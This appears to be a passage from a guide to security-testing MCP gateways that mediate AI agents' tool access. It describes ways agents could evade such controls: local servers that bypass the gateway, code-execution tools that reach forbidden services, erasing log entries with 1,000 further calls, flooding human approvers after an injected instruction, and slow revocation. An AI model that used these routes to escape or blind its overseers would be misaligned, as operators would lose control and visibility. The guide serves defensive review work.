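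Blocking network connections is not enough either, because an MCP server can run on the same machine as the agent and exchange messages with it through the operating system. MCP's authorisation rules are not meant for such servers, which take their credentials from their environment. A developer's laptop could therefore run an issue-tracker tool with its own key, and the agent could use it without sending anything over the network. A reviewer should compare the MCP servers in each agent's configuration with those registered at the gateway.

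A permitted tool can also give an agent access to a forbidden one. If the gateway lets an agent run code, that code may be able to contact the issue tracker directly, so the reviewer should repeat the connection attempts from inside the tool's sandbox. Forgotten copies of an upstream key are harder to find by searching, so an operator can instead give the gateway a new key, disable the old one, and see what else stops working because it relied on a copy. This may interrupt legitimate work, so the operator should do it when usage is low and have a way to undo the change.

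Microsoft's specification is a good template for testing failures because it lists how 14 operations should behave when something goes wrong, and each entry can become a test. Every component is supposed to fail closed, but two of the operations don't quite do so. If the database of known vulnerabilities is unreachable, the gateway logs an error and gets an empty list, as it would for a server with no known vulnerabilities. If the component that checks for changed tool descriptions has no earlier version to compare against, it saves the current version and reports no change.

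A gateway that loses its saved tool descriptions in a restart could accept a malicious description as the new baseline. Microsoft specifies two components that check for changed descriptions, and the outcome depends on which one the gateway acts on. One is a fingerprint check that treats its own failure as a possible attack. It rates a changed description as critical, while the other component rates it as informational. A reviewer can delete the saved version, change a tool's description, restart the gateway and check that the tool stays unavailable until someone approves it.

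A review should also test how the gateway handles an empty list of allowed tools. By default, the specification permits every tool when the list is empty, so a list that loads empty by mistake removes the restriction the operator wanted.

### Tamper-proof

| Area | Property | Test | Evidence in the report | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | Only the intended roles can change or stop the gateway. | Call every control-plane endpoint with each role, and without logging in. | A table of endpoints and roles | Inferred |
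| Defaults | A new installation permits no calls and has its own secrets. | Install the gateway twice, compare the secrets, and send calls before loading a policy. | Settings as delivered, with results | Inferred |
| Stored credentials | Each credential reaches only its own upstream, and agents cannot read it. | Plant a different fake key for each upstream and search for all of them. | Every place where a key appeared | Inferred |
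| Tenant separation | One tenant cannot read, change or block another's work. | Use one tenant's account to try the other's tools, sessions, policies and logs. | Each attempt and its result | AISVS draft |
| Logs | The log contains every decision, and the people and agents it records cannot alter it. | Compare it with upstream records, then try to edit it. | Missing entries and failed edits | AISVS draft |
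| Release pipeline | No single account can publish a release. | Try to publish a harmless package from test accounts. | Accounts, their rights and the results | Inferred |

The table of endpoints and roles should include actions that don't change settings. In Blueinfy's case, low-privileged users could create, stop and resume the sandboxes that ran employees' workspaces. The equivalent on a gateway would be an ordinary user being able to restart the data plane or close another user's sessions.

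A reviewer needs more than one test of tenant separation because tenants may share a process, a cache, a log and a set of credentials. Microsoft has a tenant isolation checklist for operators of its toolkit, and a reviewer can ask any gateway's vendor for something similar. If the vendor cannot list what tenants share, the reviewer has to work it out, which is slow. A shortcut is to put the same unusual word in the name of every object in one tenant, use a second tenant for an hour, and then search everything the second tenant can see for that word.

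The AISVS draft calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct who acted, for which user, under which policy version, with which arguments and approvals, and with what result. Recording arguments helps investigators but also makes the log more valuable to a thief. A gateway can reduce this risk by storing arguments separately, where fewer people can read them.

Logs also need enough space. One component in Microsoft's specification keeps only the latest 1,000 calls by default. Unless the gateway copies its records elsewhere, an agent could erase the trace of one call by making 1,000 more. A reviewer can test this by making one recognisable call, following it with 1,000 harmless ones, and looking for the first call in the company's long-term log.

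### Human approval, revocation and availability

Some calls are too risky to leave to a rule, so the gateway holds them until a person approves them. The AISVS draft requires that this person see the whole action, with nothing cut off. It also requires that the approval be tied to the exact arguments and the requester, work only once, and expire after a set time. A reviewer can test this with four attempts: change an argument after approval, use an approval twice, use an expired approval, and hide an important detail at the end of a very long argument. The first three should fail, and in the fourth the approver should be able to read the detail. The report should include both what the approver saw and what the upstream received.

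Approvers also need protection from too many requests. Under Microsoft's specification, the gateway requests approval before it checks the agent's rate limit. An agent that follows an injected instruction could therefore send an approver hundreds of requests, even after reaching its limit. To test for this, a reviewer sets the limit to 10 calls, makes 50 sensitive calls and counts the requests that reach the approver. If there are more than 10, the limit doesn't protect the approver.

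Revocation means withdrawing access that somebody or something already has. It is easy to configure and surprisingly easy to delay. Suppose a gateway accepts a token for *L* minutes without asking the issuer whether it is still valid, and remembers a caller for *C* minutes after checking the token. If the gateway's memory ignores the token's expiry, a revoked agent could keep working for up to

*L* + *C* minutes.

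An agent could keep making calls for 70 minutes after its access is revoked if its token lasts one hour and one component uses the ten-minute cache that Microsoft specifies. To measure the delay, the reviewer can have a test agent make one call per second and, in separate runs, revoke its identity, its session, its permission for one tool and the gateway's upstream credential. For each run, the report should give the time between the revocation and the last successful call, next to the company's own target.

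The AISVS draft also requires a way to stop all agents, or selected ones, within a set time. The released standard still includes a kill switch, according to *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a summary by Beard, a consultant at the assurance firm LRQA. At a gateway, the test must cover calls already in progress and agents that try to start new ones.

A gateway that fails closed also gives attackers a way to stop work, because breaking the policy engine blocks every agent. A safety feature can have the same effect. In Microsoft's specification, a tool that fails several times in a row (five by default) becomes unavailable for a minute. The specification counts failures per tool, not per caller, so one agent might be able to block the tool for everybody by deliberately sending calls that fail. A reviewer can test this by causing those failures as one tenant and then calling the same tool as another, whose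 call should succeed. The reviewer should also report how long the gateway took to recover from each failure they caused.

### Small enough to analyse

No full-featured gateway is small enough for the complete analysis Anderson wanted, but a reviewer can ask for three things that make a partial analysis more useful.

| Area | Property | Test | Evidence in the report | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
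| Threat model | It names a version, and each assumption has a test. | Run those tests on the installed version. | Assumptions with dates and results | Inferred |
| Policy semantics | The documentation predicts the outcome of every kind of rule, including when data is missing. | Write rules from the documentation, predict the outcomes and compare. | Predictions and results | Inferred |
| Regression tests | Each repaired flaw has a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one. | Run the tests on both versions. | Both sets of results | Inferred |

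If a vendor documents how its gateway behaves, outsiders can find problems without running it. For example, Microsoft's specification has a numbered list showing the order in which its gateway asks for approval and checks the rate limit. Another vendor's gateway may have the same weakness in its ordering, but without such a document, nobody outside the company could tell.

A test based on the documentation can also pass when the documented behaviour is itself a mistake. Microsoft requires conformance tests for every failure behaviour it lists, so a component that has no earlier tool description to compare against would pass its test by reporting no change, which is the behaviour a buyer should worry about. Reviewers should base their expected results on the property they want, then note where the documented behaviour falls short of it.

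Regression tests are similarly limited if they repeat only the original attack. Blueinfy's testers had escaped from the workspace by uploading a changed configuration file. The client blocked that change, but the testers then used permitted tools to run code that read the same forbidden files. It is better to test every available way of reading a forbidden file. For a gateway, this means testing that no call reaches the confidential project, rather than that one particular request fails.

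A gateway is also much harder to analyse if a language model makes the access decisions, because the same call may get different answers. *Securing the Integration Protocol*, which introduces an MCP guide from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), states as a principle that a model's request is not an authorisation decision. The AISVS draft likewise leaves access decisions to program logic or a policy engine. A reviewer should confirm that no model output can change a decision from "refuse" to "allow", and list every point where one can.

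### An example with 432 cases

Imagine a company whose gateway serves two subsidiaries as separate tenants. Agents have one of three roles (reader, support agent or supervisor) and there are 12 tools. The gateway accepts two versions of MCP. The policy engine can be working, returning errors, or too slow to answer within the time limit. Testing every combination takes

2 × 3 × 12 × 2 × 3 = 432 cases.

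Suppose both subsidiaries use the same rules. Readers may use four tools, support agents seven and supervisors ten. Nobody may use the other two tools, one of which deletes a customer's record while the other transfers an account to a new owner. When the engine is working, the gateway should forward (4 + 7 + 10) × 2 × 2 = 84 calls.

| Policy engine | Cases | Gateway should forward | Gateway should refuse |
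|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 144 | 84 | 60 |
| Returning errors | 144 | 0 | 144 |
| Timed out | 144 | 0 | 144 |
| Total | 432 | 84 | 348 |

The company has to decide only 36 of these results, one for each combination of role and tool. The others follow from three rules: both tenants have the same permissions, the protocol version makes no difference, and a call without a decision fails. If the tenants had different permissions, the company would have to decide 72 results.

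A script can run all 432 cases. For each one, it should check the gateway's reply, the gateway's log and a fake upstream's record of the calls it received. The upstream's record is the most important because a gateway could forward a call and still return an error to the agent. The slowest cases are the 144 in which the engine times out. With a five-second limit, they take 12 minutes if the script runs them one after another.

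The overall pass rate would be a poor summary. A gateway that refused everything would pass 348 cases, or 81%. A gateway that forwarded every call while the engine worked and refused every call when the engine failed would pass 372, or 86%, although its policy had no effect. The report should give the results for each row of the table and treat every wrong result as a finding.

Eight of the cases deserve an expert's time. Suppose that only supervisors may issue refunds and export the customer list. A support agent should then be refused those two tools, as well as the two that nobody may use, under both versions of MCP. The damage would be serious if any of these eight refusals failed. The script tries each call in only one way, whereas an expert can try to get around the refusal by reusing a supervisor's session, sending two tool names in one message, or delaying the engine's approval of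 another call.

Passing every case would still leave a good deal untested. The cases do not vary the arguments, so opening a ticket in a confidential project counts as the same case as opening one anywhere else. They also cover only calls that agents make to tools in their own tenant. Adding the target's tenant as a variable would double the total to 864, and the gateway should refuse all 432 of the new calls. A policy engine can also fail in part, as Cedar does when a single policy has an error. Testing this fourth engine state would add another 144 cases.

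Flaws that depend on the order of events need separate tests. If the script starts every case with a new session and an empty cache, it will miss a flaw like LiteLLM's confusion of cached identities. The script also cannot find a path that bypasses the gateway or show whether the company's 36 decisions were sensible. An injection filter needs its own statistical test.

### Comparison with the OWASP standards

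A reviewer could use two OWASP standards alongside this scope. The Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) covers web applications, APIs and services. Its current version, 5.0.0, came out in May 2025 and has 17 chapters, according to arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*. The Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) applies the same approach to AI systems. Its version 1.0 has 12 chapters and 191 requirements, and OWASP recommends that most production systems meet at least the second of its three levels.

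ASVS matches most of the published gateway flaws more closely than AISVS does. OWASP's *ASVS Index* starts with encoding, sanitisation and injection prevention, the category that covers agentgateway's argument flaw and LiteLLM's SQL injection. An earlier draft of the AISVS *Preface* limits the requirements to AI-specific risks and leaves out general application security. A vendor that met every AISVS requirement could therefore still have an ordinary web flaw in the code that checks API keys.

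AISVS adds controls that a general web standard would rarely need. Beard lists approved MCP servers, authorisation for individual tools, screening of tool replies, limits on how long an agent can run, and human approval for high-impact actions. Several of these overlap with the scope above.

Judging by the standards' stated subjects, three parts of the scope need work that neither fully supplies:

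- **Paths around the gateway.** The AISVS draft asks for network isolation between tenants and for sandboxed tools, but the reviewer still has to test the company's actual network and laptops.
- **Accounts that can publish the gateway.** AISVS has a chapter on the supply chain for models, whereas LiteLLM's attackers went through the accounts that controlled its release pipeline.
- **The combined effect of several policies.** Each check can meet its own requirement while a later step changes the request that an earlier one approved.

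AISVS also covers training data, changes to models, and the databases in which agents keep their memory, which a gateway review would not normally examine. The AISVS draft warns that a spending cap at an API gateway does not satisfy its requirement for limits inside the agent's own software, so a gateway vendor should not claim to meet that requirement on its customers' behalf. ASVS remains necessary for the gateway's web interface, where a flaw like the one in OPA's query page could give an outsider administrator access.

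A buyer should reject a report that cites a standard without its version, because levels and requirement numbers can change meaning between versions. *What's New in ASVS v5* (Yardeni, 2026) explains that levels in ASVS 5 are relative to risk and no longer mean "minimum" or "standard", so "Level 1" means something different than it did in version 4. Requirement 9.4.3 in the AISVS draft was about logs that reveal tampering, but C9.4.3 in version 1.0 is about replacing agents' credentials on a schedule. OWASP recommends including the version, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3". The OWASP GenAI Security Project also announced an Agent Control Standard in September 2026, so "meets the OWASP standard" is now even less informative.

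The standards are probably most useful before the review. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) reports that sending AISVS questions to developers during design led to fewer redesigns and less repair work. The firm gives no figures, but if a vendor answers the questions in writing, the reviewer at least has claims to test.

### Priorities for a small budget

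Suppose a company can pay for ten person-days of outside review, about as long as the ztunnel audit took. Its own staff can prepare by writing the 36 expected results, running the 432 cases, comparing the secrets of two fresh installations, and listing every control-plane endpoint. Outside experts are too expensive for that work, but they should check a sample of it.

| Days | Work for the outside reviewers |
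|---|---|
| 2 | Paths around the gateway, starting from agents' machines and tool sandboxes |
| 2 | Administration by the wrong role, and failures of the policy engine |
| 3 | Sessions, cached identities and translated requests, including the eight difficult refusals |
| 1 | Planted credentials in upstream traffic and logs |
| 1 | Accounts that can publish the gateway or change its policy |
| 1 | A retest after the repairs |

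No source ranks the tests this way, so the order is a judgement. Paths around the gateway come first because they make every other control irrelevant, and a tester can usually find out quickly whether any exist. Sessions and translation get the most time because similar flaws appeared in several independent products and an automated scan is unlikely to find them.

The ten-day review leaves out three things that a longer one could cover. Measuring an injection filter properly takes too many trials, so the company should rely on permissions instead. Fuzzing for crashes is better left running on the vendor's machines. Reading the gateway's code would take all ten days and still cover only part of it.

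A buyer of an open-source gateway usually has no right to inspect the project's release accounts. It can instead use the day set aside for that inspection to set up its own defences, by comparing each package with the published source and waiting a few days before installing routine releases. If the budget is cut to two days, the reviewers should spend one on paths around the gateway and the other on the control plane.

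### When to review again

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* recommends an assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. Its *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* applies the same timing to audit policies. A year is a long time for software that changes as fast as agentgateway, but a full review of every release would cost too much. The triggers below are inferred from the cases, and most require reviewing only part of the scope.

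| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new version of the gateway | The automated cases and regression tests, after reading the release notes for changed defaults |
| A new protocol version, policy engine or kind of rule | The automated cases with the new option added, and the failure tests |
| A new tenant | The tenant separation tests |
| Agents start to read text from outsiders | The authorisation cases with the injection filter switched off |
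| A new tool that deletes, pays or sends data out | The approval tests and an expert's attempts to overturn refusals |
| Agents start to run in a new place, or the network changes | The tests for paths around the gateway |
| A change in who can publish a release or edit a policy | The review of accounts and administration |
| A published flaw in this gateway or a similar one | The test for that flaw, immediately |

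A full review makes sense before the first production use, after a break-in, and when several of these changes have built up. Blueinfy recommends a similar split for platforms where employees build agents, with a review of the platform before the company rolls it out, continuous automated scanning afterwards, and deeper testing of individual agents that come from elsewhere.

Companies will notice some triggers more easily than others. A new gateway version comes with release notes, but a developer who connects an agent to a local tool may tell nobody. The automated connection attempts should therefore run on a schedule, perhaps weekly. The buyer also needs a contract that requires the vendor to disclose internal changes, such as a new rule for approving releases.
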